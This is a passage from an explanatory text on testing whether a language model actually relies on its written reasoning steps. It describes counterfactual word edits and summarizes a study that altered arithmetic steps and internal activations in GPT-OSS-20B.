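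Stating a foil helps with the last of these problems, but it doesn't solve them. Removing the word "dull" from a film review leaves the model to guess the missing word, whereas replacing it with "gripping" tests whether "dull" made the review negative rather than positive. To check for sensitivity to wording, testers need a control edit that shouldn't matter, such as Rastogi's sentence about Chilean football.

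A harder problem is that an edit can change how the model works. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers step by step. In a chain that should have continued "511 + 30 = 541", they changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641. Across five such steps, it followed the altered number only 39.3% of the time. But when they let it continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 continuations they checked by hand, so the low rate may not mean that the model mostly ignores its written steps.

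Kang and colleagues then altered the model's internal activity instead of the text. At one step, the model mostly followed the altered number when they intervened in its middle layers, but not in earlier or later ones. They suggest that the model detects a faulty step early on and switches to another way of finding the answer. If so, it may rely on its written steps until someone tampers with them. A tester who inserts a mistake is then comparing a correct step with an obviously wrong one, which may show little about whether the model uses the correct one.
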